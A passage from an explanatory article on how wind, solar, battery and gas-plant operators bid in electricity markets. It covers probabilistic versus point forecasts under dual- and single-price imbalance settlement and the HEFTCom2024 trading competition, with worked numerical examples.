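The quantile bids earned more while causing larger imbalances. Without a limit, the portfolio's total imbalance was more than two and a half times as large as with the point forecast, and the penalised part was also larger. But the average penalty on that part was about €13.50/MWh, compared with €19.70 for the point forecast, because the bids left the portfolio exposed mostly when penalties were low. Ea Energianalyse's *IEA Task 36 Value of Forecast* (2022) defines a good wind power forecast as one that matches generation well and results in small imbalances. A producer that judged its bids this way would have rejected all the bids that earned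 more, though small imbalances are a reasonable aim for a grid operator.

### Why the unlimited bids were hard to use

In theory, limiting the bid cannot improve average profit, but every limit in the study's table did. Problems arise when the forecast strongly favours one direction. If a surplus will almost certainly carry a penalty and a shortage almost certainly won't, the best quantile is close to 100% and the farm sells nearly its full capacity. If a shortage is likely to be the more expensive error, the farm sells almost nothing.

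Suppose the forecaster for the 100 MWh farm gives a 95% chance that the system will be in surplus, with a price gap of €20, and a 5% chance that it will be short, with a gap of €30. The farm's expected loss is €19 for each MWh it produces above its bid and €1.50 for each MWh it falls short, so it sells the 93% quantile, 93 MWh. If the system is in surplus, the farm's imbalance costs average about €5, compared with €250 if it had sold the mean of 50 MWh. If the system is short, they average about €1,300, compared with €375. The farm therefore gains about €245 over selling the mean when the forecast direction is right and loses over €920 when it is wrong. Selling the mean would be better if the true chance of a shortage were above about 21%.

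With a limit of 20% either side of the mean, the farm sells 60 MWh. Compared with selling the mean, it gains €90 when the system has a surplus and loses €165 when the system is short, so it earns more on average as long as the true chance of a shortage is below about 35%. The limit reduces profit somewhat if the forecasts are good, but the farm can still gain with much worse forecasts.

The Danish results fit this explanation. The portfolio with unlimited bids usually earned more than bidding the point forecast would have, but it fell sharply behind in a few short periods when the penalty forecasts were wrong. Zugno and colleagues expected such losses to average out over ten months, so they concluded that errors in the probabilistic forecasts had made the quantile bid suboptimal.

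The bids were also limited for practical reasons. Grid operators plan the system around what producers sell, and are reluctant to accept bids far from the expected output. Market authorities might penalise such bids as attempts to take advantage of the market. And if many wind farms sold their full capacity in the same hour, the system could end up short instead of in surplus, making the forecast behind those bids wrong.

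The other way to limit the bid is to restrict its quantile instead of its volume. If the point forecast is at the 55% quantile, for instance, the bidder may choose any quantile between 35% and 75%. This cut the imbalance cost by 23%, almost as much as staying within 20% of the point forecast. Widening the quantile limit further reduced the gain, while widening the volume limit increased it until the limit reached about 70% either side of the point forecast. However, a trader would have to choose the width in advance, and the best widths were known only after the ten months.

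A bidder could have had most of the forecasts in this test at 11:00 on the day before delivery. The exception was the forecast of the system's direction, which was made one hour ahead, so the gains are probably higher than a real bidder would get.

In a smaller simulation based on a similar idea, Hamilton, McMillan and Catterson (2015), in *Optimisation of the bidding strategy for wind power trading*, predicted whether the market would be long or short and chose the quantile to match. For one 2.5 MW turbine, this saved over £1,000 in three months compared with always selling the median, or about £130 a month per megawatt. That is similar in size to the gain from the best bids in the Danish table, about €97 a month per megawatt.

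### When the bidder already knows the prices

The Italian gain of 23% came from a bidder who knew the day-ahead price and both imbalance prices before submitting the bid. Alessandrini and colleagues simulated a wind farm of about 8 MW in the mountains of southern Italy, under a simplified two-price rule. Their forecasting method finds the 20 past forecasts most like the current one and uses the output measured on those occasions as a distribution. The point bid was the mean of the same 20 values, so both bidders had the same information about the wind, and the comparison is fair in that respect.

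But in the textbook two-price market, a bidder that knows the prices in advance can avoid every penalty without a wind forecast. If it knows that the system will be short, it sells nothing in the day-ahead market, and its entire output then earns the day-ahead price as a helpful surplus. If it knows that the system will have a surplus, it sells its full capacity and buys back whatever it fails to produce, also at the day-ahead price. In the Italian model, a surplus and a shortage could both be costly in the same hour, so the distribution still had some use, but the result mostly shows how much a producer would gain from knowing future prices.

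In a more realistic version, the bidder predicted each price as the average for the same hour over the previous seven days. The farm still earned more than with the point forecast, but the gain was considerably smaller. This second result is a better guide to what a trader could achieve.

The 23% gain also implies that the point bid did badly. If a perfect forecast of output sets the upper limit on income, the farm must have lost at least 19% of that limit by bidding the mean. The Danish portfolio lost about 4%. Forecast errors at wind farms in different places partly cancel out, which does not help a single farm in the mountains.

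Live trading rules out this kind of hindsight because the prices don't exist yet. *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (2025), for example, describes an entry in the 2024 British trading competition that used combined wind and solar distributions and came third in trading and fourth in forecasting.

### Solar power and a second chance to trade

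Solar producers have the same problem as wind producers. In *Probabilistic solar power forecasting* (2024), Visser, AlSkaif and colleagues simulated a solar plant in the Netherlands in 2020, calculating its output from weather measurements. They compared four point forecasts with three probabilistic ones. A producer with a point forecast sold the forecast amount, or nothing if the price was negative. A producer with a distribution chose the volume with the highest average income over 100 scenarios. In a second set of tests, the producer could trade once more in the intraday market, using an updated forecast.

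The table gives the year's income per megawatt of peak capacity for five of the seven forecasts. A perfect forecast would have earned €27,080.

| Forecast | Type | Day-ahead only | Plus a trade 1 hour before delivery | Plus a trade 15 minutes before delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Point | €19,723 | €23,831 | €25,820 |
| Physical model of the plant | Point | €20,596 | €22,617 | €22,786 |
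| Recent output, adjusted for the sun's position | Point | €17,083 | €25,760 | €26,910 |
| Quantile regression | Distribution | €21,723 | €25,120 | €26,967 |
| Quantile forest | Distribution | €22,047 | €24,850 | €26,712 |

The fairest comparison is between the random forest and the quantile forest. Both average over many decision trees built from the same data, but the random forest keeps only the mean of the past outputs, while the quantile forest keeps their whole distribution. In the day-ahead market alone, bidding from the quantile forest earned 12% more than bidding from the random forest and lost 32% less income to forecast errors. It earned only 7% more than bidding from the best point forecast, the physical model.

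Total imbalance was almost the same with the two forests, 375 MWh for the point forecast and 370 MWh for the distribution. But the producer bidding from the distribution sold less in advance, 959 MWh instead of 1,004 MWh, so it had smaller shortfalls and larger surpluses. It paid €6,817 for shortfalls instead of €9,772.

Visser and colleagues assumed that the producer knew the day-ahead price. They modeled the imbalance penalties as two constants added to that price, and chose the constants that gave the highest income in the test year. A real producer would have had to choose them beforehand. The best constants made surpluses and shortages about equally costly, so the best bid under the quantile rule was roughly the median. The random forest and the linear point forecast were trained to predict the mean, so a producer with a good median forecast might have captured much of the gain without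 a distribution. The study did not include such a bidder.

Not every distribution helped. The third probabilistic forecast used the last 21 recordings of output as its distribution. Bids based on it earned €18,370 in the day-ahead market, less than bids based on three of the four point forecasts.

Adding an intraday trade raised income more than bidding from a distribution did. The best result rose 22%, from €22,047 in the day-ahead market alone to €26,967 with a trade 15 minutes before delivery. With three of the four point forecasts, the producer gained more than that from the extra trade. With the random forest, the producer earned 31% more than in the day-ahead market alone, and the quantile forest's lead over it shrank from 12% to 3.5%. With a trade one hour before delivery, the simple point forecast based on recent output beat both distributions in the table. Most of the uncertainty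 that makes a distribution useful has gone by then.

The 22% gain is probably close to the most that an extra market could offer. Intraday prices weren't publicly available, so the study set them equal to the day-ahead prices. It also assumed that the producer could always find someone to trade with, so the producer could correct its errors almost for free. In the first section's example, the wind farm operator had to pay €58 to buy back a megawatt-hour sold at €50. Having to buy back electricity at a higher price like this would reduce the gain.

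Access to another market can raise profit without a better forecast. *Optimal Operation of Hybrid Power Plants* (Lindberg, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that a Swedish park earned 3.9% more profit when it could trade in the regulating market (where the grid operator buys adjustments to output) as well as in the day-ahead market. Comparing a day-ahead point bid with a probabilistic strategy that uses several markets would attribute gains like this to the forecast, even though they come from the extra market.

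Solar producers who have only a point forecast can still build a distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Stochastic Decision-Making of PV Power in Electricity Markets* (Renkema, Brinkel and Alskaif, 2024) uses conformal prediction to turn a model's past errors into ranges for its next forecast, then calculates day-ahead bids from the resulting distribution.

### When a battery makes the point forecast good enough

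A producer with a battery can also deal with forecast errors by storing a surplus or covering a shortfall. Lindberg, Zhu and Widén (2024), in *Quantifying the value of probabilistic forecasts when trading renewable hybrid power parks*, used almost two years of data from an operating park in Sweden that combines wind, solar and storage. They varied the size of the battery and of the grid connection, and compared bids based on point forecasts with bids based on distributions.

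The point forecast was preferable when the battery held 0.6 MWh for each megawatt of wind and solar capacity. In a 10 MW park, such a battery could cover a 1 MW shortfall for six hours, ignoring losses. A likely explanation is that the battery makes small errors cheap in both directions, while the quantile rule can help only if errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other.

Distributions were more valuable when the grid connection was large. This makes sense because a small connection cuts off the highest outputs. If the 100 MWh farm could send only 60 MWh to the grid in an hour, any output above 60 MWh would be cut to 60 MWh. The operator would face less uncertainty and so gain less from forecasting a distribution. The probabilistic model also raised profit per unit when the regulating price was harder to forecast than the day-ahead price.

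Bidding from a distribution cut the energy passing through the battery by 61% to 87%. Batteries wear out with use, so an operator who counts only market income would undervalue the probabilistic bids.

Lindberg and colleagues also compared a simple probabilistic forecast with a more advanced one. The simple forecast was less accurate but earned a higher profit per unit than the point-forecast models, and the advanced one did not earn significantly more. In this park, most of the gain came from using even a rough distribution.

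## What changes when surpluses and deficits are settled at one price?

Most of the gains reported so far depend on a rule that penalizes deviations in both directions. Under single-price settlement, a deviation in one direction earns exactly what an equal deviation in the other loses. A risk-neutral price-taker then has no reason to use either a point or a probabilistic forecast of its own output when it bids.

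Write π_D for the day-ahead price, π_S for the imbalance price, *x* for the volume sold and *y* for the output. The operator earns *x*π_D in the auction. Afterwards it receives π_S for each surplus MWh or pays π_S for each missing one, so its income is

$$R = x\,\pi_D + (y-x)\,\pi_S = y\,\pi_S + x\,(\pi_D-\pi_S)$$

Only the second term on the right contains the bid, and it doesn't contain the output. Each extra MWh sold therefore adds π_D − π_S, whether or not the farm produces it. If the operator expects a negative price spread (an imbalance price below the day-ahead price), it should sell as much as the market allows, and if it expects a positive spread, it should sell nothing.

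Take the 100 MWh farm again, with a day-ahead price of €50/MWh and an imbalance price of €80 if the system is short and €30 if it has a surplus. Assume that the farm's output is unrelated to the state of the system. Its average income is:

| Chance of a shortage | Expected imbalance price | Sell nothing | Sell 50 MWh | Sell 100 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €45.00 | €2,250 | €2,500 | €2,750 |
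| 40% | €50.00 | €2,500 | €2,500 | €2,500 |
| 45% | €52.50 | €2,625 | €2,500 | €2,375 |
| 50% | €55.00 | €2,750 | €2,500 | €2,250 |

Selling the mean earns €2,500 in every row. An operator that knew its output in advance and sold exactly that amount would also average €2,500, so perfect knowledge of the wind adds no revenue here. Under two prices, with losses of €15 and €5, it added €250 an hour compared with selling the mean.

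In the third row, the system is more likely to have a surplus than a shortage, yet the farm should sell nothing, because a shortage moves the price by €30 and a surplus moves it by only €20. An operator that forecasts only the more likely direction will make the wrong bid for this hour. It needs to forecast the average spread, which is a single number.

The newsvendor rule fails under a single price because its formula for the best quantile divides by the sum of the losses on a missing MWh and a surplus MWh, which is zero. If the expected spread is €5, a missing MWh costs €5 and a surplus MWh earns €5, so the losses are +5 and −5. Selling one more MWh then costs €5 whether the farm turns out short or long, so the chance of ending up short no longer matters.

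Dent and colleagues derived the same result without assuming that output and price are unrelated. A farm that tends to run short when the whole system is short earns less on average, but the reduction is the same whatever it bids. They concluded that trading between the two markets should bring the day-ahead price to the expected imbalance price, at which point every bid earns the same. The rest of their paper covers markets that settle surpluses and deficits at different prices.

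### Where the single price applies

EU grid operators had until January 2022 to adopt ACER's settlement methodology, which makes single pricing the default. Most of central Europe already used single pricing, according to Compass Lexecon. Several Nordic and eastern European countries switched between 2019 and 2024, with Bulgaria and the Czech Republic among the last, and Switzerland followed in January 2026. In an earlier count, ACER found 20 grid operators using single pricing and five using dual pricing.

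The Netherlands, Spain and Portugal still use dual pricing, but only in periods when the grid operator calls for both upward and downward balancing energy, according to *TSOs’ Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology (ISHM)* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E sees no case for abolishing the option and would like more flexibility in using it.

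Great Britain moved from two imbalance prices to one in November 2015. Cary and Morstyn (2026), in *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders*, explain that the regulator, Ofgem, wanted to reward imbalances that help the system. Suppose the system is short, the imbalance price is £100/MWh, and a gas plant with spare capacity can generate for £70/MWh. Under a single price, the plant gains £30 for each MWh it produces beyond what it sold, and the grid operator needs to buy less from more expensive plants. Under the old rule, the plant was often paid less than its fuel cost for the extra energy, so it had little reason to help.

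Zugno and colleagues tested their quantile bids in eastern Denmark before these changes, and the British penalties of 2004 and 2008 also predate them. If a Danish or British operator now sells the 25% quantile because deficits used to cost three times as much as surpluses, it is in effect betting that the imbalance price will be high.

In Spain, where either one or two prices may apply in a given hour, the quantile rule is still useful. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance of two prices, with expected losses of €15 per missing MWh and €5 per surplus MWh. If one price applies instead, the operator expects it to be €3 above the day-ahead price. Averaged over both cases, a missing MWh costs €11 and a surplus MWh costs €2.33, so the best bid is the 17.5% quantile. The bid still depends on the distribution of output, but the expected €3 spread lowers it from the 25% quantile, which would be best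 if two prices were certain.

Research has been slow to reflect the change in market rules to single-price settlement. *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering* (2025), for example, still models risk-neutral wind producers who take prices as given and settle their imbalances at two prices.

### Why bidders don't sell everything or nothing

Germany prohibits deliberate imbalances, while Great Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Denmark and France let firms take positions on the imbalance price, according to Cary and Morstyn. Compass Lexecon attributes the difference partly to how grid operators work. Operators that wait for an imbalance before correcting it may welcome firms whose own imbalances help offset it. Operators that act in advance, using forecasts and firms' production plans, want firms to stick to those plans, because if a firm and the operator both correct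 the same shortage, they can create a surplus.

Britain's rules may change. In February the grid operator, NESO, put forward several reforms in its *Reformed National Pricing Balancing, Settlement and Dispatch Call for Input* (2026). One would end trading an hour before delivery, and another would require the output that firms report to NESO to match the volume they have traded. A wind farm that expected to produce 50 MWh could then no longer sell 100 MWh. By July NESO had received 81 responses, many of them sceptical of these two reforms. Most respondents thought the evidence of harmful strategic behaviour was too weak to justify a substantial reform. NESO planned a cost-benefit analysis for later in the year.

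Even where the practice is legal, it weakens the spread it relies on. A farm that sells 100 MWh and delivers 50 adds 50 MWh to any shortage and so pushes up the price it must pay. Other firms make the same bet at the same time. Cary and Morstyn measured the combined effect of British traders that own no power plants, serve no customers, and often buy or sell power purely to settle it at the imbalance price. They removed these traders' positions from the records of nearly every half-hour from 2021 to 2024 and simulated what the grid operator would then have had to do. Because some of the traders also handle physical power, Cary and Morstyn ran the simulation twice, first removing all the traders' imbalances and then removing only those of traders with no physical volume in the period.

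The traders reduced the total imbalance by 16% to 20%. When the system and its suppliers were both short, the imbalance price averaged £169/MWh, and it would have been £181 to £189 without the traders. When both were long, it averaged £70 instead of £62 to £63. In roughly 70% of half-hours, the traders' combined position opposed the imbalance that would have existed without them. But it opposed the imbalance that actually occurred in only 43% to 57%, because in many periods their trades had reversed the imbalance. So a trader can correctly forecast whether the system would be short or long without the traders and still lose money, if enough others have done the same.

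The simulation assumes that every other firm would have had the same imbalances without the traders, which is unlikely for firms that traded with them. It also assumes that power plants would have offered the grid operator the same prices. The exact savings are therefore uncertain, but the narrowing of the spread is what one would expect if many firms bet on it.

Bidding at the limit is also risky. In the first row of the table above, selling 100 MWh instead of 50 gains €250 an hour on average, but it gains €1,000 when the system has a surplus and loses €1,500 when it is short. A small error in the estimated chance of a shortage can turn the average gain into a loss, and the bid is at its limit whether or not the estimate is right.

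### A live competition with one price

The best evidence on bidding under a single price comes from the trading half of the Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition, which Browell and colleagues built around the 1.2 GW Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and about 2.4 GW of solar power in the east of England. Each day the teams chose how much energy to sell in every half-hour of the following day. The trades were simulated, and the organisers calculated what each bid would have earned at that day's actual auction and imbalance prices. There was no intraday market, so the teams could not correct a bid once a better weather forecast arrived.

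More than 170 teams registered and 66 submitted at least one entry, but only 24 completed the competition. Most of the teams that dropped out had started poorly, so the teams in the final ranking were already fairly competent. A cable fault at Hornsea 1 on 19 January 2024 reduced how much power the farm could export, and the organisers restarted the competition to let teams adapt. The three months that counted ran from 20 February to 19 May.

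The portfolio was too large for the organisers to treat its owner as a price-taker in the imbalance market. For each MWh of surplus they lowered the team's imbalance price by £0.07/MWh, and for each missing MWh they raised it by the same amount. They had estimated this figure from the recent relationship between the system's imbalance and its price. A team's income for a half-hour was therefore

$$R = x\,\pi_D + (y-x)\,\bigl(\pi_S - 0.07\,(y-x)\bigr)$$

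Writing *s* for the spread π_S − π_D, the average income is

$$E[R] = E[y\,\pi_S] - x\,E[s] - 0.07\,E[(y-x)^2]$$

Selling one more MWh changes this by −E[*s*] + 0.14(E[*y*] − *x*). The change is zero at the best bid:

$$x^* = E[y] - \frac{E[s]}{0.14}$$

A team should sell its mean output, plus about 7 MWh for each £1/MWh by which it expects the imbalance price to fall below the day-ahead price. If it expects to produce 500 MWh in a half-hour and expects the imbalance price to be £7/MWh lower, it should sell 550 MWh. The extra 50 MWh raises its average income by £175. A bidder that ignored its effect on the price would sell the maximum the rules allowed, 1,800 MWh, and would earn about £109,000 less than if it sold its mean output.

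The formula depends on the uncertain quantities only through two averages, and it holds even if output and the spread are correlated. The price impact makes the cost of an imbalance grow with its square, so this is a case of certainty equivalence. The forecasting half of the competition asked for nine quantiles, but in the trading half they were useful only for estimating the mean.

Most teams had quantile forecasts, and many bid the median instead of the mean, which cost them little. The third-placed team, GEB, compared the two in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*. Over the competition period, bidding the output of a model trained to predict the mean would have earned £87.63 million, and bidding the median forecast £87.62 million. In a second test, on six months of 2023, the gap was £0.3 million out of £306 million.

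### What the teams earned

Bidding perfect forecasts of output without any strategy would have earned £92.0 million, only £3.2 million more than the winning team, SVK, made with real forecasts. Perfect decisions, made with knowledge of both output and prices, would have earned £105.2 million.

The £13.2 million between those two figures is the value of knowing the spread. From the formula for the best bid, the gain in a half-hour is the square of the spread divided by 0.28, so the typical spread was about £29/MWh. The teams could predict very little of the spread. Only SVK, GEB and a student team called Ihubex earned over £500,000 more than they would have by selling their median forecast, and no other team gained more than £150,000. A team would gain £500,000 over three months by predicting a spread of just under £6/MWh in each half-hour. £500,000 is about 0.6% of the winner's income.

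| Team | Trading rank | Pinball score | Income | Main way of choosing the bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 1 | 22.2 MWh | £88.9 million | Model trained to predict the best bid |
| Rnt | 2 | 24.6 MWh | £88.3 million | Median of its output forecast |
| GEB | 3 | 25.2 MWh | £88.2 million | Output forecast, adjusted for the average spread |
| UI BUD | 4 | 23.2 MWh | £88.1 million | Mostly the median |
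| Ihubex | 7 | 29.2 MWh | £87.6 million | Price forecasts and rules of thumb |
| Organisers' benchmark | unranked | 53.6 MWh | £82.2 million | Median of a forecast that ignored the cable fault |

The benchmark took no account of the cable fault and earned £6.7 million less than SVK. An ordinary forecasting mistake could therefore cost more than ten times the gain that separated the successful strategists from the rest.

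Browell and colleagues fitted a line through the teams with a pinball score below 31 MWh, leaving out one outlier, and found that each 1 MWh improvement in the score was associated with £0.18 million more income (95% confidence interval £0.11 million to £0.25 million). By that estimate, the £500,000 gained by strategic bidding is equivalent to improving the forecast by over 10%.

Under this payment rule, better distributions could add almost nothing to revenue, so the regression doesn't show that they made money. A team whose central forecast is far off will usually score poorly at all nine quantiles, so the pinball score also measures the accuracy of the central forecast, which is what the bid used. Teams that forecast well may also have been better at trading. The link between pinball score and revenue could disappear outside the range of the regression. One unranked team, ReWind, had a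 pinball score of 48.8 MWh, more than double SVK's, and still earned £87.5 million.

### How the runner-up did well without a strategy

Rnt finished second while mostly selling its median. To see how, write the income of a team that sells its forecast *f* as

$$R = y\,\pi_D + (y-f)\,s - 0.07\,(y-f)^2$$

The first term is what the team would earn with a perfect output forecast, and the last is the cost of the team's own effect on the price. The middle term depends on whether the team's error is correlated with the system's. When forecasters across Britain expect too much wind, producers as a group sell too much, the system runs short and the spread turns positive. A team that relied on the same weather forecast is also short, and buys back its missing energy at the high price.

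Most teams used the two weather models that the organisers supplied. Rnt used its own AI weather models, so its errors were less like the other teams'. Its imbalance went against the price spread in 48.9% of half-hours, two percentage points more often than for the other teams that sold their median. Two forecasts with the same average error can therefore earn different amounts, and a score based only on output will not show the difference.

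This advantage doesn't require a distribution either, because a bidder could find it by checking whether its past errors tended to coincide with a high or a low spread.

### Three ways to handle the spread

Ihubex forecast prices with several models, then used a set of rules to balance income against risk. It ranked twelfth for its output forecasts but seventh for trading, and it earned more than any other team in April and May.

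GEB gave up on predicting the spread from day to day after finding that it varied enormously but kept a similar average shape over the day. Instead, for each half-hour of the day, the team put the average spread from the previous two months into the formula for the best bid. Browell and colleagues describe GEB's spread forecasts as probabilistic, but by the team's own account the only spread figure used in the bid was the average.

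GEB later ran its final models over the whole competition period to compare its method with others. All the versions below use an output forecast trained to predict the mean.

| Forecast of the spread | Income |
|---|---|
| None (sell the output forecast) | £87.63 million |
| One average for all half-hours | £87.51 million |
| Yesterday's value for the same half-hour | £87.64 million |
| Exponential smoothing | £87.76 million |
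| Seasonal time-series model with extra inputs | £87.63 million |
| Two-month average for each half-hour | £88.00 million |

The more elaborate models mostly followed noise. In each half-hour, an error in the expected spread costs £3.57 times the square of the error, so a £10 error costs £357 even if the output forecast is perfect. Using a single average for the whole day did worse than using no strategy. In this rerun, GEB's method earned £0.38 million more than selling the median, less than the £0.5 million or more that the organisers calculated from its actual bids. Over the six months of 2023, the gain was £1.3 million, or 0.43%, the same percentage as in the competition period.

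SVK calculated what the best bid would have been in each past half-hour and trained a model to predict that bid from its output forecasts, the calendar and average price statistics, without forecasting the spread separately. Its bids were on the right side of its own median 56% of the time, and it did especially well early in the morning and late in the evening, when the sign of the spread was fairly predictable. Learning the bid directly may use information that a two-step method discards, but one win in one competition isn't enough to tell how much the method contributed, especially since SVK also had the best output forecast.

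The extra income came with larger swings. Over the competition, SVK lost more than £591 in one half-hour out of twenty, Ihubex more than £818, and Rnt more than £43. Most of the strategic bidders sold slightly more than the portfolio produced, which exposes a team to very high prices when the system is short. Across all the competitors, those that took more risk tended to earn less, and SVK and Ihubex were among only three teams that earned more by taking it.

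### Why this competition couldn't settle the case for distributions

The organisers wanted to find out how forecast quality affects income, and they got a clear answer for the central forecast. Under their payment rule, a team could not earn more by knowing the shape of its distribution, because the best bid depended only on the two averages. Rnt came second with a single number per half-hour, and GEB's simple averages beat more complex models, as the formula predicts. Neither result shows how a distribution would perform in a market where the formula does not hold.

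The British market is such a case in at least one respect. Browell and colleagues point out that the relationship between the system's imbalance and its price is nonlinear, and that nobody knows it at the time of the day-ahead auction. The imbalance price generally follows the most expensive action the grid operator has to take, so it can jump when cheap plants run out. If a 300 MWh deficit raises the price by far more than a 300 MWh surplus lowers it, an imbalance no longer costs the same in both directions, and the chance of a large deficit affects the best bid again.

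## When does an uncertain price call for a distribution, and when is its average enough?

A wind farm operator doesn't know how much it will produce, while the owner of a gas plant or a battery usually knows what it can deliver but not what the power will be worth. To work out which forecast different bidders need, Beykirch and colleagues wrote the average result of a risk-neutral price-taker as a formula and checked which features of the forecast appear in it. Whether a bidder needs the distribution of the price or only its average depends mainly on whether the bid can respond to the price.

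### Volumes without price limits

Suppose a bidder commits only volumes and knows its own output and demand. Write *V_t* for the volume it sells in hour *t* (negative if it buys), π_t for the price, and *K*(*V*) for the cost of delivering the whole schedule. Its average profit is

$$E\Big[\sum_t \pi_t V_t - K(V)\Big] = \sum_t E[\pi_t]\,V_t - K(V)$$

The bidder chooses the volumes at noon, so the price multiplies fixed volumes and doesn't affect what the plant or battery then has to do. Only the mean price of each hour therefore remains in the formula. This holds however complicated *K* is, even with start-up costs, minimum running times and battery losses.

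A battery that buys 1 MWh at night at a mean price of €40 and sells it in the evening at a mean price of €90 earns €50 on average, ignoring losses. This average is the same whether the night price is always €40 or swings between €0 and €80, and whether or not the two prices rise and fall together. The distribution affects only how much the profit varies from day to day, which a risk-neutral owner ignores.

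But the forecast has to be a mean. Suppose the price at 18:00 is always €90, while the price at 19:00 is €80 nine times out of ten and €300 the other time. The median at 19:00 is €80 but the mean is €102, so a battery owner who ranks the hours by their medians will sell at 18:00 and earn less on average.

Hirsch and Ziel (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* that the operator of a battery that charges for one hour and discharges for one hour only needs to know which hours have the lowest and highest mean prices, not what those prices are. A forecast can be badly wrong about the other 22 hours and still lead to the same bid, as long as its prices for them fall between those for the two chosen hours.

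### A price limit can replace a forecast

Suppose a gas plant burns €50 of fuel per MWh, and tomorrow's price is equally likely to be €30 or €70. If the owner can submit only a volume, selling 1 MWh gains €20 half the time and loses €20 the other half. The average profit is zero, the same as staying out of the market, so knowing the full distribution doesn't help the owner.

Now suppose the owner can submit a limit order to sell at €50 or more. The plant then runs only when the price is €70, which happens half the time, and earns €20 per MWh when it runs, or €10 per MWh on average. The owner needs no forecast to do this. Even an owner who was wrongly certain that the price would be €30 would lose nothing by entering the order.

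Beykirch and colleagues prove the general case by splitting the average profit into the parts earned at prices below and above the plant's fuel cost. Selling loses money at every price below the cost, so the best curve offers as little as possible there. At every price above the cost, it offers as much as possible. A forecast estimates how often each case will occur, but it doesn't change the best volume in either case. An owner of several plants adds a step to the curve at each plant's cost. The result also covers lignite plants, which are so expensive to restart that they run almost all the time.

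The €10 therefore comes from the format of the bid. In this example, a trading study that compared a fixed volume chosen from a point forecast with a bidding curve built from price scenarios would show a gain of €10 per MWh, all of which would seem to come from the scenarios. A fair test gives both bidders the same kind of order.

The gain from the limit order is largest when the mean price is close to the plant's cost. If the two possible prices were €80 and €120, the plant would run at both and the limit would add nothing.

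### Start-up costs make one hour's bid depend on the next

Most gas plants cost money to start. Suppose a plant is off, starting it costs €20 per MW, and it can sell 1 MWh in each of two hours. What is the lowest price at which the owner should sell in the first hour?

If the plant ends up running only in that hour, the hour has to cover the whole start-up cost, and any price below €70 loses money. If the plant is going to run in the second hour anyway, the owner will pay for the start in either case, so any price above €50 is worth taking. When the second hour's order clears with probability *q*, the break-even price for the first hour is

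$$L_1 = 50 + 20\,(1-q)$$

The owner can't work out *q* from the mean price alone. If the second hour's price is €40 or €80 with equal probability, its mean is €60, the order clears half the time, and the best limit in the first hour is €60. If the price is €45 four times in five and €120 otherwise, the mean is still €60, but the order clears only one time in five, and the best limit is €66.

To see what a wrong limit costs, suppose the first hour's price is equally likely to be anything from €40 to €80. The second hour's price is independent of the first and is €80 with probability *q* and €40 otherwise. The table gives the average profit over both hours for 1 MW.

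| Chance that the second hour clears | Best limit in the first hour | Profit with best limit | Profit with a limit of €50 | Profit with a limit of €70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €68 | €2.80 | −€1.25 | €2.75 |
| 50% | €60 | €10.00 | €8.75 | €8.75 |
| 90% | €52 | €18.80 | €18.75 | €14.75 |

An owner who leaves the start-up cost out of the bid does almost as well as possible when the second hour is nearly certain to clear, but loses money when it probably won't. An owner who puts the whole cost into the first hour does well when the second hour probably won't clear, but poorly when it is nearly certain to.

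If the two prices are related, *q* has to be the chance that the second hour clears given the price in the first, so the owner needs the joint distribution of the two prices. Beykirch and colleagues found that joint distributions for pairs of neighbouring hours are enough for a bidding curve, however many hours the day has, because a start depends only on whether the plant is on now and was off an hour ago.

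They left out block orders, which sell the same volume over several hours and which the exchange accepts or rejects as a whole. In this example the owner could offer 1 MW for both hours at an average price of at least €60, which covers the fuel and the start. This order needs no forecast and earns €2, €10 and €18 in the three rows of the table. That is at most €0.80 less than the best pair of separate limits earns, so once again a more suitable order provides most of the benefit of the forecast.

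### How much the distribution adds

Beykirch and colleagues measured the gain by simulating a plant with start-up costs over two periods. They kept the total cost of one start and two hours of fuel constant and varied the start's share of it. With that total scaled to €100 per MW, the price in each hour followed a bell curve with a mean of €45 and a standard deviation of €10. Running in both hours would bring in €90 on average and cost €100, so the plant should run only when prices turn out high.

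They compared three forecasts: the correct joint distribution of the two prices, the correct distribution of each hour's price with the two treated as independent, and the two means. The bidder could submit bidding curves with any of the three. The optimisation used 300 price scenarios, plus 30 extra price levels with a combined weight of 1% to give the bidder more places to put the steps of its curve. They then tested each set of curves on 10,000 simulated price pairs and averaged the results of ten runs.

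Without start-up costs, bidding with either distribution earned no more than bidding with the average prices. With them, the gain was small when the start made up a small share of the total cost, and it rose with that share. The gain was smaller when the two hours' prices were strongly correlated. Accounting for the link between the hours helped noticeably only when the correlation was very strong. Otherwise, the separate hourly distributions did about as well.

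The break-even formula suggests why correlation shrinks the gain. With a start-up share of 20%, fuel costs €40 per hour and a start costs €20. If the two prices are always equal, the plant should run in both hours or in neither, so the owner should offer at €50, half the total cost, whatever the distribution. If the prices are independent, the best offer is about €58 in each hour, and finding it requires a distribution. Offering at €50 would then lose €0.31 on average, while offering at €58 would earn €0.71.

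Prices in neighbouring hours usually move together, so the gain for a real plant may be towards the low end of what the simulation found. The parameters also favoured using the distribution, because Beykirch and colleagues chose them so that the right schedule was not obvious. They note that all forecasts do equally well if prices almost never cover the plant's costs.

### Storage with price limits

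A battery owner who adds price limits to its orders has a problem that a gas plant doesn't, because its purchase and sale can clear separately. If only the purchase clears, the battery holds unsold energy. If only the sale clears, it may have nothing to deliver. The owner then has to repair the position in another market.

Suppose the night price is equally likely to be €20 or €60, and the evening price is equally likely to be €60 or €100. The owner places an order to buy 1 MWh at night for at most €40 and another to sell it in the evening for at least €80. Assume the exchange executes both orders or neither.

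- If the two prices rise and fall together, the orders never both clear, and the battery earns nothing.
- If the prices are independent, both clear a quarter of the time, and the battery earns €20 on average.
- If one price is high whenever the other is low, both clear half the time, and the battery earns €40 on average.

The distribution for each hour is the same in all three cases, and without price limits the battery would have earned an average of €40 in each case. The limits can only reduce earnings here, because they reject trades that would have made money. An owner needs the joint distribution to see this.

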